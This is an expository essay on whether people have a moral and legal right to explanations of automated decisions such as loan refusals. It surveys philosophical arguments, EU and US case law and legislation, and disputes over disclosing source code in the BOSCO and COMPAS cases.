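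The right comes in two forms. People harmed by a decision can demand a *remedial* explanation of what happened and why. Kim and Routledge's example is a married couple who applied for Apple's credit card in 2019. The husband received a limit twenty times higher than the wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better, and customer service blamed the algorithm. She needed an explanation to find out who should put the matter right. In their view, a genuine apology also includes an explanation. An *updating* explanation tells people how a company has used their data since they agreed to its use, so they can decide whether to keep trusting the company. Even people whose data was used only to train a model, such as the past customers in the lender's records, can ask for one.

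The word "uniquely" is the weak point in Kim and Routledge's argument, because they allow that a readiness to explain may not be the only sign that a company deserves trust. A certificate from an independent auditor might do as well for some purposes. Their argument is also much weaker where consent is unnecessary. A tax office doesn't ask for consent before it examines a return, but people may still want to know why it accused them of fraud.

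Seth Lazar's argument fits the tax office better. He argues, as summarised in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023), that automated systems intensify the power that some people have over others. Those who authorise this power (in a democracy, the citizens) must be able to determine whether officials are using it legitimately and with proper authority, and they can't do this without explanations. The argument supports explaining decisions to the public, but it gives weaker support for explaining them to an individual applicant. It also applies less clearly to private lenders than to state agencies, because nobody voted to give lenders their power.

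*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that anyone who makes a decision about a person owes that person duties of consideration. Some are epistemic, concerning what the decision-maker believes and on what basis, and others are practical, concerning how the decision-maker acts. Decision-makers who rely on opaque systems sometimes violate these duties, which is a strong reason not to use such systems for high-stakes decisions such as loans and parole. This objection to using a system is different from a right to an explanation afterwards, because even an excellent explanation would not make up for a lender's failure to consider an applicant's case properly.

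All of these arguments could apply to a loan officer's decision as well as to a network's. This is the main claim of Jongepier and Keymolen (2022) in *Explanation and agency*, which they call the symmetry thesis. They argue that people have a general moral right to an explanation when someone makes a choice that significantly affects them and that they don't understand. The right covers some automated decisions because they meet these conditions, but the use of a machine adds no further reason for it. A lender that replaced its network with an officer who relies on hunches would still owe applicants an explanation.

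### Arguments that there is no such right

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) consider a right to an explanation of a specific decision, a right based on what a state must be able to justify to its citizens, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. They argue that each is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to give people what they want from it.

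The loan network illustrates all three complaints. If the clerk recorded a missed payment by mistake, the applicant needs to see the record, and an explanation adds little. If the lender used a network as large as Nubank's, it might have no accurate explanation to give. And if the worry is discrimination, comparing approval rates between groups will uncover more of it than explaining many individual decisions.

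Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right. It is hard to know how rare they are, because errors that only an explanation would reveal stay hidden when none is given. It is also unclear that rarity should matter so much, since people have good reason to want a right of appeal even if most court judgments are correct. A stronger part of their case is that other measures serve the same ends with less burden, but this has to be argued separately for each end. It is plausible for finding discrimination in a large population and much less so for recourse, because applicants can't learn from an audit what to change.

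They also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions in science policy. This objection has less force against Jongepier and Keymolen, because the right they defend isn't limited to automated decisions.

Taylor doubts that automated systems can provide the required explanations. People often want to know which factor, if absent, would have reversed the decision. In the small network, the missed payment is such a factor, and it is easy to find. Taylor calls it an open question whether anyone can reliably find such factors in complex systems.

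Knowing which factor led to a decision often isn't enough. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant lacks a long history of loans. A long history may count because it indicates how responsibly someone uses credit, or only because people who have one tend to be richer. The second basis is arguably less fair, so an applicant who wants to judge the decision needs to know why the factor matters. But reasons in this sense explain people's actions, and Taylor compares asking an automated system for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained.

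However, the lender's staff do have reasons for their choice of inputs, training data and cut-off. Taylor replies that companies often keep such reasons hidden too. But a company can be made to reveal what it knows, whereas there are no reasons in the network to uncover. The objection therefore counts more against demands for the reason behind a particular weight than against demands for the lender's reasons for its design.

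Taylor adds that taking the right seriously would subject banks, hospitals and police forces to far more scrutiny than actuaries and bank managers ever faced. The case for the right therefore has to be very strong, though, as she says, this objection does not refute it.

Cordasco and Véliz (2026) raise a narrower objection in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. An explanation helps people defend their interests only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (someone else can check it). In open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the criteria along the way, these qualities conflict with accuracy. For example, if a company hiring for a new kind of job lets recruiters use only criteria that they can state and an outsider can confirm, such as years of experience, the recruiters may have to ignore signs of talent that they recognise but can't put into words. Cordasco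 and Véliz find the same trade-off in human decisions and an analogous one in AI systems. They conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot support a general right to detailed explanations, because respecting it would make decisions systematically worse.

Credit is a mixed case, because a lender can define default in advance, down to the number of days, but uses a network to discover what predicts it. The objection also has limits. Cordasco and Véliz believe that organisations still owe detailed explanations in some cases, for reasons of legality, fairness or trust. Vredenburgh's general rules are less detailed than the explanations Cordasco and Véliz have in mind, so a recruiter could perhaps provide those rules without losing much accuracy.

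### Comparison with human decision-makers

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that much proposed regulation would hold AI to a higher standard of transparency than people normally have to meet, and a higher one than necessary. Human decisions are opaque too. A loan officer who refuses an applicant may cite a missed payment, but nobody can check whether that was the real reason, and the officer may not know either. If people only have to give a plausible reason, not a record of their brain activity, it seems unfair to demand a complete account of every weight in a network.

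This is a good argument against demanding a complete account, but it doesn't show that the existing standard for people is high enough. Jongepier and Keymolen's thesis, for example, would hold people and neural networks to the same standard, and could require more from the loan officer than banks now provide.

Alex John London (2019) drew a similar comparison with medicine. Doctors recommend many treatments because trials have shown that they work, although nobody fully understands how. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) reports London's conclusion that preferring an explainable system over a more accurate one is a mistake where medical knowledge of causes is lacking. That preference would lead to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests for patients.

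The comparison is weaker for loans. A patient and a doctor usually want the same thing, and the patient can decline the treatment. A loan applicant and a lender have partly opposed interests, since the lender may profit from a cautious rule that refuses many people who would have repaid. Evidence that the rule works for the lender therefore gives the applicant no reason to accept it.

Buijsman objects that even if outcomes are what matter, the relevant outcome is usually the decision of a person who has seen the model's output, and people use accurate models badly. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with help from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) found the opposite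 problem among 181 professional recruiters who assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

These results show that an accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, but not that explanations would help, and Buijsman admits that current explanations typically fall short. A defender of accuracy could also reply that the lender should let the network decide alone. Buijsman proposes instead that organisations give opaque AI a supporting role, in which a person makes the decision and can explain it without referring to the AI's output. A loan officer might use a network to find documents that deserve a closer look, then decide from the documents themselves.

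Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) accept and defend a double standard, arguing that automated systems should sometimes be more transparent than people. Several differences between a network and a loan officer support their view. An applicant can argue with an officer, but automation often removes the person who would hear a complaint. When Indiana tried to automate its welfare decisions, claimants who used to phone their caseworker to find out which paper was missing had nobody to call, according to a state senator quoted by Vredenburgh. Pamuk adds that the link between inputs and outputs is less likely to make intuitive sense, and that people who follow a model's advice reinforce its patterns, which makes the system harder to reform. A network's mistakes are also hard to anticipate. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange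 traffic light.

Some of these differences need remedies other than explanation, though. If nobody answers the lender's phone, for example, the lender could hire someone to do it.

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks that both sides compare AI with the wrong people. Society expects an ordinary person to give reasons that others can follow, but doesn't expect this of a structural engineer, whose reasoning most people couldn't understand without years of training. Relying on the engineer is still reasonable because institutions license engineers and withdraw the licence from bad ones, and because independent experts tend to agree. If transparency matters mainly as a sign that a system deserves trust, opaque AI might earn trust in the same way.

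Where a decision can seriously affect someone's welfare, Ross sees no case for an opaque process if a transparent one could do the job equally well. If it couldn't, the benefits of doing the job must outweigh both the harm of failing at it and the harm of leaving it undone. For example, if a transparent model ranked borrowers slightly less accurately than a neural network, someone would have to decide whether the extra accuracy justified the opacity, bearing in mind that the less accurate model would also refuse some people who would have repaid. Ross expects these conditions to rule out many of the most controversial systems already in use.

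Agreement between independent experts is harder to reproduce. Ross suggests training several models of different designs on different data and checking whether they reach the same decision. The two loan networks fail this test, since one rejects the application and the other approves it. A patient whose doctors disagreed like that would want to hear their reasons. The institutions that certify AI are also young, whereas society has learned over a long time which professional bodies to trust.

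Even perfect certification would serve only one of the three purposes, by helping to justify the network's use. The applicant would still not know that repaying €1,000 would be enough, or that the lender had wrongly recorded a missed payment.

### What follows if the sceptics are right

None of the sceptics concludes that a lender may refuse people however it likes. Taylor would judge automated systems by their results. On this view, if a system consistently favours the rich or reinforces racial injustice, that is enough reason to act, even if nobody has found the cause inside the network. The lender would have to disclose figures on whom it approves and refuses, and on how often its predictions are wrong.

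Those figures would not help the applicant whose record wrongly shows a missed payment, since one clerical error barely changes a network's overall accuracy. The applicant would need access to their own record and a person with the authority to correct it and run the application again. A lender can provide both without explaining the network. It could also check whether a correction would change the decision by running the model once more, whatever the model's size.

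The harm to recourse would be greater. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect people's control over their own lives. The lender could still publish general advice on how to become a better borrower, but an applicant who is €1,000 short of approval would not find that out. Huang and Grote object that the sceptics' alternatives protect people as members of a population and leave out what individuals can do for themselves.

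Some mistakes would still come to light only through an explanation. Kyle Behm's record could have been correct in every detail, and he could have read all of it without learning that the personality test had ruled him out. A compromise is to require an explanation only when there is some evidence of error or unfairness. Vredenburgh finds this acceptable for hiring, where a single decision matters less than a refusal of credit, so she and the sceptics are closer in practice than the titles of their papers suggest. But people need some information before they can produce that evidence, and Behm had his only because a friend happened to tell him. A legislature that doesn't want people to depend on such luck can require explanations from every lender or employer, whether or not philosophers agree that there is a moral right to them.

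## Establishing what the law requires

Several legislatures require explanations, but what a refused applicant can demand depends on where they live, what they applied for and how much of the decision a machine made. In the European Union, applicants can rely on data protection law and consumer credit law, and the AI Act adds a right whose practical effect is still uncertain. US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

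### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained what these rights involve in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract for €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment.

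Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK anything more. It had sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK could not tell from this how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the company disclosed nothing further. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, so CK sued again.

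The Administrative Court in Vienna, which heard the new case, found clear signs that the information was also false. According to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good, but the actual profile had led to her being treated as unable to pay €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who concluded that Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose at least the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check these disclosures, the expert also wanted a list of the scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required this much disclosure.

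### The dispute over a right to explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which courts use to interpret the law but which creates no rights by itself.

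Lawyers disagreed for years about how much explanation the GDPR requires. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it gave people no right to an explanation of a particular decision, only a limited right to be informed about how the system works in general. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if people can use it to exercise their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

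Courts and regulators were divided too. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required companies to disclose only how much each factor counts across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view in another case. The Berlin data protection authority went further in 2023, fining a bank €300,000 for refusing to tell a credit card applicant with a high income and a good credit record why its algorithm had rejected the application.

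It was also unclear who had to explain a decision when one company calculated the score and another made the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, had given a refused loan applicant a score and an outline of its method, but kept the weighting secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Had the court accepted SCHUFA's argument, the agency would not have had to explain the score, and the bank often couldn't have done so because it didn't know how the score was calculated.

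The Court had suspended CK's case until it decided the SCHUFA case. The Vienna court then did not withdraw its questions, because the SCHUFA ruling had not settled what an explanation must contain.

### What the Court of Justice requires

In February 2025, the Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. It reasoned that the purpose of the right is to let people express a view on the decision and contest it, which they can't do properly unless they understand the reasons for it. The Court also compared translations of "meaningful" and treated their different meanings as complementary. The Dutch version uses a word for useful, the Romanian one for relevant and the Polish one for important.

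The organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result, and the person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so the Court ruled out both a complex mathematical formula on its own and a detailed description of every step. The complexity of its system doesn't excuse an organisation from this duty.

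The lender with the small loan network would therefore gain little by sending the applicant its seven weights or a record of every multiplication. As one acceptable method, the judges suggested telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The lender could write:

> We used your income of €30,000, your debt of €12,000 and the one missed payment on your record. Income raises the score, and debt and missed payments lower it. You scored 5, and we approve applications that score 10 or more. You would have scored 12 without the missed payment, or 10 with €1,000 less debt.

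This letter gives the applicant a fact to check and a way to qualify next time, even though it contains no formula. The words "actually applied" also seem to exclude an explanation based on a simpler rule that only approximates the network.

In CK's case, the Court said that if Dun & Bradstreet had produced two different results, it had to explain the difference between the actual profile and the score it had sent her. She was also entitled to see the profile.

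People can check the facts without relying on the right to explanation. The Court based the right to check them on another part of Article 15, which entitles people to see the personal data an organisation holds about them. If a clerk recorded the missed payment by mistake, the applicant can ask for the record and demand a correction, even while the lender disputes what its explanation must contain.

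The Court did not adopt the expert's list, so the Vienna court still had to decide exactly what CK should receive. The Court also did not expressly require a company to defend its criteria. An applicant who reads the sample letter learns that a missed payment lost them 7 points, but not why it is reasonable to hold one missed payment against someone. CK also had to wait more than five years after her first court victory to learn what she was entitled to.

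### Trade secrets as a ground for refusal

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a lender's neural network could easily qualify. Under the GDPR's preamble, a person's right of access to their data should not harm trade secrets, but this must not lead an organisation to refuse all information.

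In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court of Justice ruled that an organisation that considers some of the information secret must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the information contains other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores probably would. The Court also rejected an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever this would reveal a business or trade secret, because a member state can't decide the outcome of this weighing in advance.

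The applicant therefore may not see everything, but someone independent can check whether the lender's account is true. If Dun & Bradstreet had to show a judge both the score it sent to CK and the profile behind the refusal, the judge could compare them without publishing the formula. A court may also want to examine source code, which an explanation for the applicant would rarely need to include.

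In 2016, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin was less demanding about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. It allowed a judge to consider the tool's score at sentencing although the company kept its method secret. As Górski describes the case, the secrecy was acceptable because the sentence had a separate rationale. This makes sense if the judge would have passed the same sentence without the score, but if the score changed the sentence, the separate rationale doesn't explain the part of the decision that the defendant wants to challenge.

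### Consumer credit law and the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions, which leaves a gap. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, notes that adding a person takes a decision outside Article 22 only if that person has the training and authority to depart from the machine's proposal. But on a common view, Article 22 did not apply if someone properly reviewed each case, even if they tended to trust the machine too much. The SCHUFA ruling narrowed the gap by covering scores on which the decision-maker draws strongly, but a lender can still argue that its staff decide for themselves.

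A new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, sets a much lower threshold. Article 18(8) applies whenever the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data. The consumer can then demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. They can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. Consumers get these rights through the national laws that implement the directive. It doesn't cover mortgages, which have a separate directive.

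Article 86 of the AI Act covers more kinds of decisions. It applies to decisions based on output from the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Besides credit scoring, the list includes systems for selecting job applicants, admitting students and granting public benefits. A person is entitled to an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

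The right to an explanation was a late addition by the European Parliament, and Wendehorst and Dorffner call it the only individual right in the strict sense in the Act. They acknowledge that the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for it. But they assume the legislature meant to add to the protections in the GDPR, and conclude that Article 86 covers in principle any use of AI that could substantially influence the result. On this reading, a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after reading the system's ranking would be entitled to an explanation, even though a person made the decision.

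Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right. Górski infers that it doesn't apply to credit scoring at all, because the Consumer Credit Directive already covers credit scoring. This inference seems too broad, because "to the extent" suggests that the AI Act should fill any remaining gaps. Wendehorst and Dorffner also list credit scoring among the uses that Article 86 covers. CK's phone contract might fall into such a gap if it were not a credit agreement under the directive and an employee had made the decision with the help of a score.

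### Whether the delay of the AI Act reaches Article 86

In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. A year earlier, Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) had told consumers that the right to explanation would apply from 2 August 2026. Whether that date is still correct depends on the wording of the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

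The amendment postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the delay does not formally apply to it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment left the Act's general starting date at 2 August 2026, and Article 86 has applied since then.

A lender has a good argument that it owes nothing under Article 86 yet. The article covers only "high-risk" systems, and Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. An applicant could reply that Annex III already names credit scoring, and that the reasons for the delay don't apply to explanations. The European Parliament and Council postponed the duties because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, and a lender needs none of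 these to explain a refusal.

The lender's other argument is harder to answer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed chapter takes effect only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this also exempts a lender from Article 86 for as long as it keeps its existing system. The preamble extends the exemption to later copies of the same type and model, so a bank that buys an unchanged scoring system in 2028 could also be exempt. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining a network, which changes its weights but not its general form, would count as a significant change in design.

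Even if Article 86 applies, many people won't know that they can use it. The Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is used on them, but this duty, in Article 26, has been postponed. For now, someone refused a loan in the EU has a firmer basis for seeking an explanation in the GDPR and the new consumer credit rules.

The GDPR could change as well. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an organisation could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make it easier to automate decisions, but the proposal kept the right to contest them. The law firm White & Case's summary of the July amendment, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, notes that the rest of the Commission's package is not yet law. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the German IT security firm usd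 expects agreement on the remaining parts in the first half of 2027.

### Duties in the United States and Australia

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or to tell them that they can ask for the reasons. The lender generally has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. Under the regulation that implements the act, the lender must give reasons such as "missed payment" or "level of debt", and cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score or meet its internal standards.

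The duty applies to any refusal of credit, however the lender made the decision. This fits Jongepier and Keymolen's thesis that people are owed the same explanation whether a human or a machine decides. Americans also don't have to prove that a decision was automated, which an outsider can rarely do.

However, the reasons can be very brief. According to the official commentary on the regulation, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It must name the real factor even if the applicant can't see what that factor, such as the age of their car in the example the commentary gives, has to do with creditworthiness. The loan applicant would learn from "missed payment" and "level of debt" which record to check, but not that €1,000 less debt would have been enough.

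The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that lenders can't avoid giving specific reasons for refusing credit by saying that their algorithm is too complex to understand. In 2023 it added that lenders must not tick the nearest reason on a sample form if the real one is different. The bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, because the withdrawal didn't change the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or Regulation B. But applicants lost a clear official statement that they could quote to a lender who blames the algorithm.

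The federal duty covers credit, so it would not have helped Kyle Behm, whom a personality test ruled out of a series of jobs. New state rules cover more kinds of decisions. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 but repeatedly delayed its start. The state's duties now apply from January 2027 and cover decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. If a system contributes to a decision against someone, the deployer must tell them what role the system played and give them a way to correct wrong data and seek human review.

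California's privacy rules on automated decisions also apply from January 2027. When a system replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision, people can ask the business about the system's logic and how the business used the output. The business can leave trade secrets out of its answer, whereas in the EU a court or authority decides whether secrecy is justified. An ordinary loan applicant may get little from these rules, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal law on financial privacy.

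Australia's new duty, which applies from 10 December 2026, is mainly to inform the public rather than to explain decisions to the individuals affected. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use to make significant decisions, and what kinds of decisions these are. The duty also covers programs that do something substantially and directly related to a decision that a person makes. Someone refused a loan could learn from the lender's privacy policy that it uses such a program, but not why it refused their application.

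| Law | Trigger | Content | Who informs whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A solely automated decision with significant effects, including a score on which the decision-maker draws strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The organisation responsible for the processing informs the affected person on request |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8), from 20 November 2026 | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effects on the decision | The lender informs the consumer on request |
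| EU AI Act, Article 86, formally from 2 August 2026 | A decision with significant effects, based on output from a listed high-risk system | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision | The deployer informs the affected person on request |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refusal of credit, however the lender reached it | The specific principal reasons | The lender informs the applicant, in some cases only on request |
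| Colorado, from January 2027 | A decision against someone on matters such as credit, jobs or housing, to which an automated system contributed | The system's role, and how to correct data and seek human review | The deployer informs the affected person |
| California, from January 2027 | A significant decision in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment | The logic of the system and how the business used its output | The business informs the consumer on request |
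| Australia, from 10 December 2026 | Use of personal information by a program that makes, or substantially and directly contributes to, significant decisions | The kinds of information and decisions involved | The organisation informs the public in its privacy policy |

### Who must explain a bought model

Many lenders buy their scores or models from another company. If an agency calculates the score and the lender draws strongly on it, the agency owes the applicant an explanation under the GDPR, following the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings. The applicant can also demand one from the lender under the Consumer Credit Directive. An EU applicant should write to both, since each may know something the other doesn't.

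A lender that buys a model and runs it on its own computers will normally have to explain the decision under all the EU laws in the table. It can't pass this duty to the seller, which may never see the applicant's data. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that a deployer, such as the lender, also can't escape the duty under Article 86 of the AI Act by saying that it used a high-risk system only in a minor way. They accept that Article 86 does not apply if the system's provider has validly classified it as exempt because it has no substantial influence on decisions.

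The lender may be responsible for an explanation it cannot give. Górski points out that several firms may share the work of building and running a model, and that each may know little about the others' parts because of technical problems, poor communication or trade secrecy. The AI Act will require providers to give deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output, but this duty has also been postponed to December 2027. Until then, a lender has to secure this information in its purchase contract. At a minimum, it needs the factors that determined each score, the ability to rerun a case with corrected data, and documentation of how the seller built and tested the model.

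### Formal compliance without substance

A lender could formally meet all these duties without helping the applicant understand the decision. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction". Developers designed most explanation methods to find faults in their own models, and the output is of little use to a consumer. He gives the example of telling an applicant that their age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. Such figures can also mislead. If a bank discloses that income has 50% of the weight in its model overall, applicants may assume that their income was the problem, even if their credit history was decisive in their own case.

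Górski supports this with studies, some of them his own, in which legal professionals saw the output of common explanation tools. The tools highlighted the passages that counted most towards an AI system's classification of a text. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and were unsure what to make of the highlighted words. Tax lawyers found the explanations completely unlike anything they normally worked with. These studies support the claim that raw technical output is hard to use. They are weaker evidence about loan applicants, who would be reading about their own finances, and they don't show that a plain letter based on the same output would fail.

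Górski wants EU law to require justifications. Judges don't have to report what went on in their brains, but they have to set out the facts and the law and argue from these to the result. Polish judges who rely on an expert can't simply state that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank shouldn't be able to justify a refusal just by citing a credit score either. It should give the applicant the relevant facts, the legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them to the refusal.

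Under the ruling in CK's case, a lender already can't satisfy the GDPR with a complex formula or a bare list of weights, which rules out the worst of what Górski criticises. His proposal would also require the lender to explain in the sample letter why it counts missed payments and why its rules permit a refusal on that basis, so the applicant could dispute the policy as well as the facts.

A justification can also differ from the real reason for a decision. This matters less with a judge, because the parties can appeal against the written reasons, but a network will apply the same weights to the next applicant whatever reasons the lender gives. If the lender told the applicant that responsible lending rules forbid a loan when debt is too high for income, the argument would be legally respectable but would hide the missed payment that changed the outcome. The lender should therefore establish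 what the network did before arguing that the result was acceptable.

Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications from the case file and the output of technical tools. He warns that they can present false information as fact, and plans to add a layer of logical rules to support the models. A well-written letter could make errors harder to notice unless it is checked against the actual profile. The score that Dun & Bradstreet sent to CK was easy to understand, and she had reason to doubt it only because the phone company had turned her down.

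## Giving access to code and model weights

A judge or an applicant's expert who doubts a lender's explanation may want to examine the system itself. They will usually ask for "the code", but with a neural network that can mean any of these:

- the program that runs the model and calculates the score
- the program that trained the model by adjusting the weights to fit past records
- the weights themselves, which are a file of numbers
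- the surrounding software, which collects the inputs, compares the score with the cut-off and handles exceptions such as a blank field on a form

An expert who receives only the program that runs the model can learn almost nothing about a decision. The lender's two equally accurate networks run on the same program, but one refuses the applicant and the other approves because their last weights differ.

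Access to the training program isn't enough either. Nobody can use it to reproduce the weights without the past records, and even with them, it may produce different weights if it starts from different random numbers.

The software around the network can determine the outcome of a case on its own. If it enters a 1 whenever an applicant leaves the field for missed payments blank, someone with an income of 30, a debt of 12 and no missed payments who skips that field would score 5 instead of the correct 12. An expert who inspected only the network would not find this error.

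### BOSCO, a program that contains its own rules

If programmers wrote a system's rules, as with Spain's BOSCO program, the source code contains the grounds for a decision. Spanish law entitles poorer households to a discount on their electricity bills, 35% for "vulnerable" customers and 50% for "severely vulnerable" ones. The income limits depend on the household, but some groups, such as large families, qualify whatever their income. Electricity companies have had to check applications with BOSCO since it went into service in 2017. They enter the applicant's details, and the program returns a green or a red flag, which they must follow. It normally gives no reasons for a red flag.

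Civio, a foundation that monitors Spanish public institutions, asked for the source code, technical specification and test results in September 2018. The national transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the source code, which it regarded as intellectual property. The ministry handed over a description of what the program does and a set of test cases. According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, the foundation revealed errors in 2019 that had kept eligible people from getting the discount. Civio told the courts that BOSCO had refused widows and had asked large families for consent that the law didn't require. Civio had found these errors without the source code, and wanted the code to check for others.

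Two courts sided with the government. In September 2025, Spain's supreme court overturned their rulings and ordered the government to give Civio the code (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). The judges accepted that copyright protects BOSCO, but held that the government had to weigh the possible harm against the public interest in disclosure. Copyright exists largely so that creators can recover their investment, which mattered little here because the state had written the program itself to perform a public task.

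The government also warned that attackers could search the code for unknown flaws and use them to break into databases with tax records or the names of victims of gender violence. The judges replied that this risk exists for any program, so if it were reason enough to refuse disclosure, nobody could ever obtain source code. They added that outside scrutiny can reveal flaws early, and that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app.

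The government had already explained what BOSCO was supposed to do. The Tribunal Supremo considered this insufficient, because no one could check whether the program's instructions matched the law without seeing the code. It gave extra weight to the facts that applicants received no reasons from BOSCO, that no independent authority supervised such programs, and that an automated error recurs in every similar case.

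However, the court did not accept that BOSCO was itself a kind of regulation, which would have put it outside copyright. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) argues that public algorithms should be as transparent as regulations, because they also determine decisions in advance. Governments have to publish their regulations, so on this view a court would have much less to weigh when deciding whether to grant access.

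Suppose the ministry had trained a neural network on past decisions about the discount. The court described source code as an algorithm written in a programming language, so the ministry could claim to obey the same order by handing over the program that runs the network, without the weights. Civio would have a good reply, since Spain's transparency law covers content in any format that a public body holds. But even with the weights, Civio could not compare the network with the law rule by rule. There might be no weight or group of weights that corresponds to "large families qualify whatever their income". Civio would have to run the network on many test households and check the results against the law. An order about a neural network should therefore name the weights and the surrounding software as well as the program.

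Partial disclosure is also less useful with a network. As a fallback, Civio had asked for only the part of BOSCO's code that makes the decision. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) argues that the authorities have a legal duty to release part of a document if they can't release all of it. A reader could understand BOSCO's rule for large families on its own, but three of the loan network's seven weights would be useless or misleading without the other four.

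### COMPAS, a method that stayed secret

Eric Loomis was the defendant in the Wisconsin case about COMPAS, the commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Prosecutors had accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report for the sentencing judge included three COMPAS scores, all high on a scale from one to ten. The judge cited the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation, and imposed sentences with a total of six years of initial confinement.

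Loomis objected that he couldn't check the scores because the developer, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his appeal, pointing out that he could see his scores and verify a list of 21 questions and answers, such as the statement that police had arrested him 12 times. A loan applicant in this position could check the income, debt and missed payments and see the score of 5, but could not find out how the lender calculated the score from those figures.

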